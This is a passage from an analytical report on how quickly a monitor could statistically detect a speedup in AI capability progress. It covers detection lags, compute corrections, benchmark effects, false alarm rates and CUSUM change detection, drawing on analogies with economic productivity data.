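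Correlated errors add further delay. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, studied measurements such as atmospheric ozone and ultraviolet radiation, where one unusually high reading tends to be followed by another, and such runs look like trends. If φ is the correlation between one error and the next, the time needed to detect a trend grows by a factor of about [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3). In one of their examples, a trend that would take 16.3 years to detect with independent errors takes 23.4 years when φ is 0.5.

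Successive AI models may have correlated errors too, for instance when they come from one developer whose models do unusually well on the benchmarks in use. A monitor would then learn less from several sizes of one model released on the same day than from the same number of unrelated models. The correlation, φ, is hard to measure. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that when φ is estimated from two years of monthly data (24 points), a predicted detection time of 13.6 years has a 95% interval from 9 to 20 years. A monitor following record-setting AI models would have about 16 points.

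Weatherhead and colleagues found that a sudden shift in level, such as a new instrument or a volcanic eruption might cause, can also lengthen detection time by 50% or more. In AI, a new version of a test suite or a one-off advance could have the same effect. If the monitor has to allow for a jump of unknown size at the break, T₀ grows by 59%, because models released soon after the break no longer help to distinguish a steeper slope from a higher level.

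The speedup may also be gradual. Suppose the slope of the index takes a year to double, rising steadily from 15 to 30 points a year. After six months, the extra progress is a quarter of what a sudden doubling would produce. The table applies each complication separately to the index example, with the lag counted from the start of the speedup.

| Complication | 2x, very long baseline | 2x, 18-month baseline | 1.3x, 18-month baseline |
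|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 months | 5.4 months | 19 months |
| Unknown break date | 5.2 months | 7.3 months | 33 months |
| Correlation of 0.5 between successive errors | 6.0 months | 9.0 months | 52 months |
| Possible jump at the break | 6.6 months | 6.7 months | 19 months |
| Speedup spread over a year | 9.4 months | 11.7 months | 24 months |

The figures for correlated errors are the least certain, since Weatherhead and colleagues' approximation works best with long series. Allowing for a jump does not change the time needed to detect the 1.3x speedup, because by 19 months the periods before and after the break are about equally long, and a jump does not affect the estimate of the slope change when they are.

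With both an unknown break date and a correlation of 0.5, a doubling takes about 13 months to detect with an 18-month baseline, and a 1.3x speedup takes about two decades.

Using only record-setting models, as Epoch AI and METR have done by default, makes the trend depend partly on how many competitive models are released, because a record is a maximum. If σ is 2 points, the higher score from two equally capable models will be on average 1.1 points above their true level, and the highest from four will be 2.1 points above it. Doubling the number of competitive releases would therefore raise the records by almost a point even if progress were no faster. A record set by luck can also keep a later, slightly better model off the list.

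More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with values interpolated for the days between records, and again with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its broad conclusions held. Including every model would avoid selecting only record-setters, but it would add weaker models and more scatter. Under the formula, 60 models a year are better than 8 record-setters only if the scatter among the 60 is below about 5.5 points.

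### The rise in US productivity growth in the 1990s

Economists have faced the same problem with labour productivity, the output per hour of work. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich write that US productivity grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% until 1995, and about 3% again from 1996, and that nobody detected these shifts until well after they had begun. Annualized quarterly growth had a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, more than twice the size of the shifts.

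*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of long-run growth, in percent a year, that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) published at the time.

| Published early in | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
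| CBO | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| CEA | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| SPF | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The CEA's estimate was almost the same in early 1999 as in 1995, and all three estimates rose sharply in 2000, about four years after the acceleration. The slowdown of the 1970s took at least as long to recognise. The CEA lowered its estimate from 2.8% to 2.4% in 1974, but did not cut it to 1.5% until 1979.

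A delay of several years is roughly what we would expect statistically. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of productivity growth is about as large as the shifts themselves. The noise also accumulates, because in their model a bad year permanently lowers the level of productivity. Detecting a shift therefore requires averaging growth rates over several years, and the error of the average falls only with the square root of the number of years. If the break date is known, the baseline is very long and the error rates are the same as before, a shift as large as the yearly noise takes z², or about six years, to detect. The lag in such a series grows with the square of the noise, much faster than in the AI examples. AI capability could behave partly like this if an unexpected advance raises the level of every later model.

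Forecasters also had good reason to be cautious. Edge and colleagues found that their estimates are closely reproduced by a simple rule that moves the estimate of long-run growth each year by 11.5% of the gap between it and the latest year's growth. A forecaster following this rule would have closed less than half of the gap five years after a permanent shift, but a faster rule would have reacted more to temporary swings.

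Statistical tests did not settle the question quickly either. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, used US labour productivity in durable goods manufacturing to illustrate tests for a break at an unknown date. In 2004, Edge and colleagues reported that such a test on the standard nonfarm series gave a p-value of about 10%, which is not significant at the 5% level. Including farms lowered it to about 1%. The test allowed for only one break, but growth in the series had slowed before it sped up.

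Early data were also wrong. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, report that the figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, although revised data show that growth had started to rise before 1995. Reports from individual companies suggested that computers were making workers more productive, but some analysts attributed the gains to the business cycle. Their doubts faded only when productivity kept growing through the 2001 recession.

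The revisions also changed the baseline. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows that average productivity growth between 1989 and 1995 was 0.89% a year in the September 1996 data but 1.40% in the February 2000 data. Part of the difference came from a 1999 decision to count software as investment. Someone who compared new figures with the old baseline would have mistaken that part for an acceleration.

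Other data could have shortened the delay. In an earlier paper, Kahn and Rich found that productivity figures alone gave too little evidence of a change in regime. They added workers' pay and consumer spending, each measured per hour worked and adjusted for inflation, because economic theory predicts that these follow the same long-run trend as productivity. With only the data available at the time, their model would have detected the acceleration within two years. But for about a year from mid-2005, weak growth in pay made the model falsely signal a return to slow productivity growth. The signal disappeared after statisticians revised pay growth upwards.

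## Separating faster algorithms from more compute

A bend in the capability trend is evidence of faster algorithmic progress only after a correction for compute. The correction follows from the equation C = k ln F + b, which gives the yearly change as

growth of capability = k × (growth of ln F) + growth of b

The first term is what developers gain by using more compute, and the second is what they gain from better algorithms and data.

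### Splitting the capability trend

Ho and colleagues measured a rise of 0.55 units a year at the frontier (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The growth of b accounts for 0.297 of this, which leaves about 0.253 for compute. With k at 0.168, this implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about fivefold a year for the models that use the most compute, so the split is at least plausible.

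On these figures, algorithmic progress accounts for 54% of capability growth. If it doubles while compute keeps growing as before, the total slope becomes 0.253 + 0.594 = 0.847 units a year, only 1.5 times the old slope. If the total slope instead doubles to 1.10 while compute growth stays the same, subtracting the same 0.253 leaves 0.847 for algorithmic progress, 2.9 times its old rate of 0.297.

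The table repeats both calculations for the lowest and highest k among the paper's three LLaMA families, keeping total growth at 0.55 units and compute growth at 4.5-fold a year. The last column gives the detection lag for a doubling of algorithmic progress in the earlier index example with a very long baseline.

| k | Share of growth from algorithms | Total slope if algorithmic progress doubles | Algorithmic progress if total slope doubles | Lag for a doubling of algorithmic progress |
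|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67% | 1.7x | 2.5x | 5.4 months |
| 0.168 | 54% | 1.5x | 2.9x | 6.3 months |
| 0.20 | 45% | 1.5x | 3.2x | 7.0 months |

In the same example, a doubling of capability growth takes 4.1 months to detect. A doubling of algorithmic progress takes about 50% longer to detect because it adds only a little over half as much to the slope, and the detection lag is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the added slope.

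The true range is wider than the table suggests, because Ho and colleagues think algorithms could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. At 0.5, a doubling of that contribution would take about four and a half months to detect. At 0.1, a doubling would raise the total slope by less than a fifth and take about 13 months to detect.

Faster growth in compute can produce almost the same bend. If compute growth rose from 4.5-fold to 20-fold a year, which doubles the growth of ln F, the total slope would rise 1.46-fold. Capability scores alone could not distinguish this from a doubling of algorithmic progress. But the supply of chips makes such a surge hard to sustain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A single developer could still outpace the industry for a while by moving chips from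 serving customers to training.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Economists usually estimate total factor productivity as the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain, known as the Solow residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers estimate algorithmic progress in the same way, as the gain in capability that compute does not explain. The estimate therefore includes gains from any compute that the monitor fails to count.

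The paper also argues that the scale-dependent gains described earlier make it impossible to cleanly separate the contributions of algorithms and compute. In its extreme example, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stall however good the algorithms became. But the paper offers another reading of the evidence, in which developers found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up and so had a reason to look for them. Under either reading, a monitor's comparison is most trustworthy when compute grew at the same pace before and after the suspected break.

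Compute can also cause algorithmic progress, because developers test new methods by training trial models. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the large companies spend a lot of their compute on such experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of this effect, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles within months at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Halving the growth rate of a developer's total research compute in the model also halves the growth rate of its AI models' time horizon.

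Under this model, doubling compute growth would double the whole capability slope. A monitor who subtracted only the effect of training compute would report that algorithmic progress had doubled, which would be correct by the definition used here. But the cause would be more chips, not AI systems taking over research. Whitfill and colleagues concede that their central assumption is contestable, since it makes experimental compute the only limit on new ideas and leaves out human and AI research labour. Data on experimental compute would help to show which of the two causes was behind a given speedup.

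### Errors in compute estimates

Tracking b directly requires the training compute of every model in the series. An error in a model's compute figure shifts the estimate of b by k times the logarithm of the error. With k at 0.168, a threefold error shifts the estimate by 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.18 units. That equals four months of frontier progress at 0.55 units a year.

If all the compute estimates are too high by the same factor, the slope of b is unaffected. Errors that differ from model to model add to the scatter. The next table adds compute errors to the index example, in which the trend rises by 15 points a year and individual models scatter by 2 points. It gives the lag for detecting a doubling of algorithmic progress, assuming the compute errors are independent of that scatter.

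| Typical error in compute | Added scatter | Lag, very long baseline | Lag, 18-month baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 6.3 months | 9.6 months |
| 1.5-fold | 1.9 points | 7.7 months | 13 months |
| Twofold | 3.2 points | 9.5 months | 20 months |
| Threefold | 5.0 points | 12 months | 37 months |

(The 9.6 months is slightly below the 10.4 given earlier because the slope rises by a factor of 1.54, not exactly 1.5.)

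With threefold errors, correcting for compute can do more harm than good. A monitor who has good reason to think compute growth was steady may do better to track the uncorrected capability trend and adjust for compute once at the end.

Twofold and threefold errors are realistic for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and often don't disclose training compute. Epoch AI lists missing compute figures among the main reasons published rates of progress are so uncertain. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the record training runs in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and warns that the figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may be revised. Outsiders therefore have at best a rough estimate of the compute used to train the closed models of 2026.

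More information about compute is public for companies than for individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers have for research, training and inference (running finished models). Such totals can show whether a company's compute growth changed, but not how much compute went into a particular model. Estimating them also takes some guesswork. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from tax filings and spending estimates, but had to guess which chips the company used, what they cost and how heavily it used them.

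Comparing models that used about the same amount of compute is one way to avoid the uncertainty in k. Ho and colleagues grouped models within a factor of √2 of a reference level and measured how fast the best score in each group rose. The median rate was about 0.4 units a year, but the groups ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. Few models were available at the highest compute levels, where a monitor needs them most. The groups go up to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After a tenfold gap, there are two more near 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which overlap and contain three models each.

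### Other causes that can look like a speedup

Even a perfect record of the main training run would not rule out several ways that capability scores can rise faster without the kind of progress a monitor is looking for.

A developer can let a model compute for longer before it answers. This raises the score without changing training compute, so the formula counts the whole gain as growth in b. Only the part of the gain that comes from training methods that teach the model to use the extra time well is algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores depend on how much compute a model uses per question. Where they had results for a model under several settings, they kept the best one, so a trend towards longer thinking would steepen their curve.

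To separate faster algorithms from more compute, a monitor can run the older and newer models at several budgets and compare them at equal cost. The newer model's training is better if it leads at every budget, but if it leads only when more is spent on it, the gain comes from the extra spending. The comparison is harder when the older model cannot use a large budget, because its score stays flat as spending rises. In July 2026, METR published a survey of ways to compare AI agents whose performance changes with spending.

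Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and an automatic check rewards its successes, uses training compute that belongs in F, but Epoch AI says there is too little public data on it to work out a trend. Suppose that a developer increases its compute for reinforcement learning from 5% to 100% of the amount used in its main training run over one year, while outsiders count only the main run. If each FLOP is equally useful in both stages, the uncounted growth amounts to about 0.11 units. Algorithmic progress would then seem to run at 0.41 units a year instead of 0.30, a speedup of nearly 1.4 times, even though its actual rate had not changed.

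Such an effect should fade once reinforcement learning takes a stable share of compute, whereas a real trend break would persist. Waiting to see which happens is slow, so it would be much better to have the developer's figure for total training compute. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning is also real algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's literature review cites an estimate that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach a given score on two science and mathematics benchmarks. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress arriving almost at once.

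The date when progress speeds up seldom helps to identify the cause. In its study of the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers began using more inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning and introduced models that write out their reasoning. Epoch AI uses the label "reasoning models" for all three changes together.

Distillation and synthetic data add to the hidden compute described earlier. The better data counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used here, but the compute used to produce it should count as an input.

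According to Epoch AI, distillation lowers the cost of matching a capability that a larger model already has, but does not by itself let a developer go beyond the largest model it has trained. A speedup that appears only among cheap models catching up with the frontier, while frontier records stay on their old trend, would therefore suggest distillation. This evidence is harder to interpret when frontier models are themselves partly distilled, which Ho and colleagues think may be true of OpenAI's o3. When they added known distilled models to their analysis, the estimated rate of progress fell from a factor of about 6 per year to about 5, so distillation is unlikely to explain most of the progress they measured. They could not check the effect of synthetic data in a similar way because they did not know how much of it recent models used.

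Developers also buy data with money rather than compute. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A sudden rise in that spending could speed up the trend. The speedup would count as algorithmic progress by definition, but it might last only while the budget kept growing.

### Training aimed at the measured tasks

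A developer that trains on material resembling a benchmark needs less compute to reach a given score. Whether to call this algorithmic progress depends on how far the gain extends to other tasks.

The time horizon is open to this criticism because METR's tasks resemble work that developers train for. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its result by fine-tuning on machine learning and cybersecurity prompts. When it was written, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could move the time horizon noticeably. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's original suite, have public solutions that models have probably seen in training.

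Both points cast more doubt on the level of the time horizon than on a change in its slope. Public solutions raise the scores of old and new models alike, unless newer models have memorised more of them. Targeted training would steepen the trend only while developers were doing more of it each year. The small number of long tasks mainly adds scatter, which delays detection but does not make a false speedup more likely than a false slowdown.

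Ho and colleagues found specialisation in Anthropic's Claude models, which scored higher than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a picture was taken. Their earlier comparison of benchmarks that developers do and do not report covered levels of capability, so a monitor checking a suspected speedup would have to repeat it separately for the periods before and after the break, or test old and new models on tasks written after both had finished training.

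### Do easily checked tasks represent progress in general?

The measures that show the clearest acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes performance easy to measure and also easy to improve through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that tasks with less checkable answers may not have sped up as much. METR limited its finding on Anthropic in a similar way. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes the finding as applying to "well specified tasks", and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said the index it used might overstate the real improvement for this reason.

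The result on WeirdML V2, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is consistent with this concern. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. But its answers can be checked too, so the lack of acceleration may have more to do with what training targeted than with whether answers can be checked. The short baseline mentioned earlier may also explain it.

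Evidence on whether AI speeds up ordinary work is mixed. METR (2026) reported that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. In a later study, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, and that interval also includes zero. The change between the studies suggests that AI became more useful, but METR believes the later figures may understate the benefit because the developers and tasks with the most to gain dropped out. Measurements at two points in time give only one rate of change, so they could not show whether usefulness is accelerating even if they were not noisy.

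Scores on different benchmarks tend to move together. Ho and colleagues' single capability number explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is good evidence of a common factor across the tasks that researchers test, but it doesn't extend to tasks that no benchmark covers, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter guesses that benchmark tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

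Some people use revenue as a measure because it covers many kinds of work and does not depend on checkable answers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration may come from a change in the mix of companies. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

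A total can accelerate when its parts grow at different constant rates. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The same can happen to a capability frontier when a developer on a steeper trend overtakes the others and begins to set all the records, so a monitor should check whether the acceleration also appears within individual companies.

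How much the dispute matters depends on what the monitor wants to know. Fox suggests in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that software tasks might be the most important, even though progress has been uneven across fields. Much of AI research consists of programming and running experiments, so an acceleration confined to those tasks is already significant if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research. Someone who wants to predict effects on medicine or law needs measurements from those fields, with a baseline long enough to show whether progress there has also sped up.

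## Simulated detection and the rate of false alarms

The lag formula assumes each model's capability score is known, but a real monitor has to estimate the scores from benchmark results and also search for the date of the bend. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress with a known speedup and checked how soon their method detected it. The method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also reported a speedup in 38% of the simulations that had none.

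### How the simulation works

The simulation covers a period such as 2020 to 2030, in which 600 models appear at random dates. Their capabilities follow a straight line that becomes at least twice as steep at one point, for example at the start of 2027. Each model deviates from the line by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about a month of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier.

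Thirty benchmarks also appear during the period. Their difficulties start half a unit above the first models' capability and rise at the same pace, with some random variation of their own, but their rise does not speed up.

The simulation then converts model capabilities and benchmark difficulties into scores, using the same S-shaped curve used in the ECI. It tests each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discards scores below 5% or above 95%.

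The detector receives only the remaining scores. It estimates every model's capability from them, as Epoch AI does for real models. It then fits a line with a single bend, mainly to the frontier models, and places the bend at the date that gives the best fit. It divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it, and a ratio above a threshold, such as 2, counts as a detection.

### What affects the detection time

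Noise had the largest effect on detection time. When Ho and colleagues raised the noise eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. The lag formula predicts a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4, because the lag grows as the two-thirds power of the noise.

Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The difference is probably this small because the detector concentrates on frontier models, and the frontier soon consists mostly of models that sped up.

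The size of the speedup made surprisingly little difference to how long detection took. In the simulations, a fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or an eightfold one. The formula, by contrast, predicts a lag 3.7 times shorter for an eightfold acceleration than for a doubling, because the eightfold one adds seven times as much slope. Such a small effect is unusual for a detection method. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), for example, finds that the average delay of a standard method is long for faint changes and short for pronounced ones.

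One possible explanation is that the detector needs several models after the bend to estimate a new slope, however steep. Another is the high false alarm rate. If noise alone often produces a detection, some early detections in the runs with a real speedup must also be due to noise, and these do not depend on the speedup's size.

### How realistic the simulation is

The simulation uses a realistic amount of data. The real dataset has 179 models, nearly all from 2023 to November 2025, or about 60 a year, as in the simulation. It has 1,324 scores, or 7.4 per model, while each simulated model is scored on seven or eight benchmarks before the extreme scores are removed.

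The noise level is much less realistic. A standard deviation of 0.05 units places almost all 60 models a year close to the frontier, but real models differ far more. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.42 units higher than the company's GPT-4.5, released seven weeks earlier, and the trend accounts for only about 0.07 units of that gap. Someone monitoring real models can leave out the weaker ones, but then has perhaps eight record-setters a year. Even these scattered by about 0.08 units in the estimate used earlier for the index example.

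Estimating capability is also harder with real data. The paper describes random variation in capabilities and difficulties but none in scores, so each simulated score follows exactly from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Real scores typically miss the fitted curve by about 10 percentage points, partly because some models are unusually good at particular kinds of task. Ho and colleagues also think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet. This could make the newest models look more capable than they are, which is a particular problem when looking for a recent speedup.

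The simulated speedup is also an abrupt bend, the kind of change the detector is designed to find. In a summary for general readers, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations may be more gradual and need different methods to detect.

The paper is inconsistent about some of its settings. It describes the simulated trend as based on 0.55 units a year, but its example of 3.5 units over ten years gives 0.35, which would make the lag about a third longer under the formula. The smaller group of accelerating models is 25% of the total in the main text and 10% in the appendix. The equation for capability also leaves out the noise after the bend, probably by mistake. These problems don't change the broad result, but two to three months is closer to a best case than to what a monitor should expect.

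### Why a short lag brings false alarms

A slope estimated from very few models can easily be wrong by a factor of two. In the earlier index example, the trend rises by 15 points a year and models typically scatter around it by 2 points. If the first model after a supposed bend comes out six weeks later and scores 2 points above the old trend, the estimated slope increases by 16 points a year. That more than doubles it, even though a 2-point deviation is ordinary.

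Even a monitor who knew the old trend exactly would see an apparent doubling about 17% of the time after one model, falling to about 2% after two. The detector also searches for the date of the bend, which makes false alarms more likely.

The detector uses the same threshold, a ratio of slopes of 2, however much data there is, whereas a standard 5% test requires a larger change when data is scarce. An estimated ratio of 2.1 passes whether it is based on three models or thirty. A ratio of 1.9 fails even if the data establish it beyond reasonable doubt. If the true ratio is exactly 2, the estimate at any given time has about a 50% chance of falling below the threshold, and collecting more data doesn't change that.

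Ho and colleagues' detector had an average false alarm rate of 38%, so their result does not show that a monitor could detect a doubling in two to three months at a 5% false alarm rate. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and how long the detector ran, so the average is not a monthly or yearly rate. By the lag formula, lowering the false alarm rate from 38% to 5% at 80% power would make the lag about two-thirds longer, increasing it from 2–3 months to roughly 3.5–5 months.

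The paper reports the false alarms openly and recommends using the detector to flag cases for further investigation. But the general summary says the method can "reliably detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months" without mentioning the false alarms. If a detector reports a speedup in 38% of cases where there is none, it would also report one in 38% of cases with a real speedup even if it could not distinguish the two at all.

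### How likely an alarm is to be right

The probability that an alarm reflects a real speedup depends on the false alarm rate, the test's power to detect speedups, and how common speedups are.

Suppose a speedup occurs in 100 of 1,000 monitoring periods and the detector has 90% power, so it detects 90 of the 100 speedups. With a false alarm rate of 38%, it also reports a speedup in 342 of the other 900 periods, so only 90 of its 432 alarms (21%) are correct. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it raises 45 false alarms, and 67% of its alarms are correct.

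The table repeats this calculation for other rates and for a prior chance of 30%. It also gives the lag for detecting a doubling in the index example with 90% power and a very long baseline.

| False alarm rate | Lag | Chance the alarm is right, 10% prior | Chance the alarm is right, 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 2.5 months | 16% | 42% |
| 38% | 3.1 months | 21% | 50% |
| 14% | 4.0 months | 42% | 73% |
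| 5% | 4.6 months | 67% | 89% |
| 1% | 5.3 months | 91% | 97% |

For a doubling in the pace of progress, waiting another month and a half is worthwhile because it changes an alarm from probably wrong to probably right. Smaller speedups require a much longer extra wait. For a 1.3x speedup with an 18-month baseline, reducing the false alarm rate from 38% to 5% increases the lag from 11 months to 24.

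The absence of an alarm is informative even when the false alarm rate is high. In the example with the 38% rate, the detector raises no alarm in 568 periods, and only 10 of these contain a speedup. The probability of a speedup therefore falls from 10% to just under 2% when there is no alarm.

Combining several weak signals also helps, if they are independent. With a 10% prior, two independent alarms, each with a 38% false alarm rate, would raise the probability of a speedup to 38%, and three would raise it to 60%. But measures of AI progress are rarely independent. The ECI and METR's time horizon cover many of the same models, so a model that does unusually well on one will often do so on the other.

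### Testing again every month

A false alarm rate of 5% applies to a single test. If a monitor tested every month and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without a speedup would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Successive tests share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Tracking several measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four independent measures, each tested once at 5%, would give at least one false alarm 19% of the time.

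The simplest correction is a stricter threshold for each test. Limiting false alarms to 5% of years requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.43% for each of twelve independent monthly tests. The estimate then has to exceed 2.63 standard errors instead of 1.645. At 80% power, this increases the lag in detecting a doubling in the index example from 4.1 to 5.2 months.

Another safeguard is to check a suspected speedup against models that weren't used to find it. In its 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI repeatedly fitted its candidate curves to earlier data and measured how well they predicted later models. In its version of the bent line, it also added a bend only if the better fit outweighed a penalty for the extra parameters. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. This is a sensible way to study the past, but someone monitoring for a new bend would have to wait six months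 for the data to run the same check.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

Ho and colleagues describe their detector as ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing, which is designed for data that arrive one observation at a time, might do better. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) survey sequential methods, including CUSUM (cumulative sum), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*.

CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. For each new observation, it divides the observation's probability if the change has happened by its probability if it has not, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the total. The total tends to fall before a change and rise after it. CUSUM resets the total to zero whenever it would drop below zero, so a long period without a change does not delay detection of a later one. The method reports a change when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

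The following run applies CUSUM to the index example, with a major model every month and a half. It assumes the old trend is known and is set to detect models that average 2 points above it. With a scatter of 2 points, each model adds its distance above the old trend, minus 1, to a running sum, which is reset to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The pace doubles just after the fourth model. The deviations are invented but typical of this scatter.

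| Model | Months since speedup | Points above old trend | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | +3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | +4.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 4.5 | +4.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 6 | +8.5 | 14.5 |

With a threshold of 2, the first model triggers a false alarm, and the monitor then detects the real speedup after three months. With a threshold of 6, there is no false alarm, but detection takes four and a half months. By a standard approximation, false alarms would occur in the long run about every 17 months at the lower threshold and about every 15 years at the higher one.

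Checking only the newest model detects the speedup later than CUSUM does. For false alarms to be as rare as with the CUSUM threshold of 6, the threshold for a single model would have to be about 4.8 points above the old trend. In this run, the eighth model is the first to reach it. CUSUM raises the alarm earlier because it combines the scores of the sixth and seventh models, neither of which is unusual by itself.

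Xie and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a much smaller change, a shift in the data's average of a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2 on the logarithmic scale, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect the change sooner but produces a false alarm at observation 112.

They also give a formula for the average delay when false alarms are rare, approximately |ln α|/D observations, where α is the number of false alarms per observation and D is the average evidence that one observation provides after the change. Halving the frequency of false alarms therefore adds ln 2/D observations to the delay, however rare false alarms already are. Each halving adds about 1.4 observations for a shift as large as the scatter (D = 0.5) and about 139 for the faint shift in their example (D = 0.005). A trend break is more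 favourable for detection than a fixed shift because the gap from the old trend keeps growing, so each later model provides more evidence than the last.

CUSUM still needs a good baseline. In the index example, an old slope estimated from 18 months of data has a typical error of about 1.3 points a year. If the true slope were that much steeper than the estimate, new models would soon average more than a point above the projected trend. The running sum would then climb until it triggered an alarm, even though the true slope had not changed.

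### Early alarms and late alarms

How reliable an alarm needs to be depends on what people will do in response. As a rough rule, a measure is worthwhile if the probability of a speedup exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. An alarm that is right 21% of the time can justify measures that cost up to about a fifth of the loss they would prevent. Asking a developer for its training compute, or testing more models, could easily meet this standard. Halting a training run would often need much stronger evidence.

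Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a demanding alarm that would go off late. They wanted a common minimum that the leading developers could all accept, so they started from the companies' existing thresholds. Anthropic's, mentioned earlier, is two years' progress in one year. OpenAI's is one model generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" without giving a number.

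The first two versions, a year at twice the old pace and three months at five times the old pace, both put a developer one year ahead of the old trend. Anterola and colleagues chose the second because reaching it requires more advanced capabilities. Their alarm goes off when a company's ECI score rises at least five times as fast as its old trend over at least three months. They keep the old trend fixed because a baseline that included recent models would rise along with a gradual acceleration and might never show a break.

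Random scatter would almost never trigger this alarm. With a scatter of 2 points per model, a fivefold rate over three months would add about 16 points beyond the old trend, nearly six times the typical error in the difference between two models' scores. But the alarm misses even large speedups if they are less than fivefold. Anterola and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, using approximate scores from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Mythos scored 161, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 about four and a half months earlier. The alarm did not go off because that rate, 44 points a year, was only 2.7 times the old trend of 16.

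The old trend would have given a rise of only 6 points in that time. If Anthropic's models also scatter by about 2 points, the extra 10 points are more than three times the typical error. That is reasonably strong evidence of faster progress, but choosing a striking release after the fact makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and two models are too few to tell a lasting change in the trend from a one-time jump.

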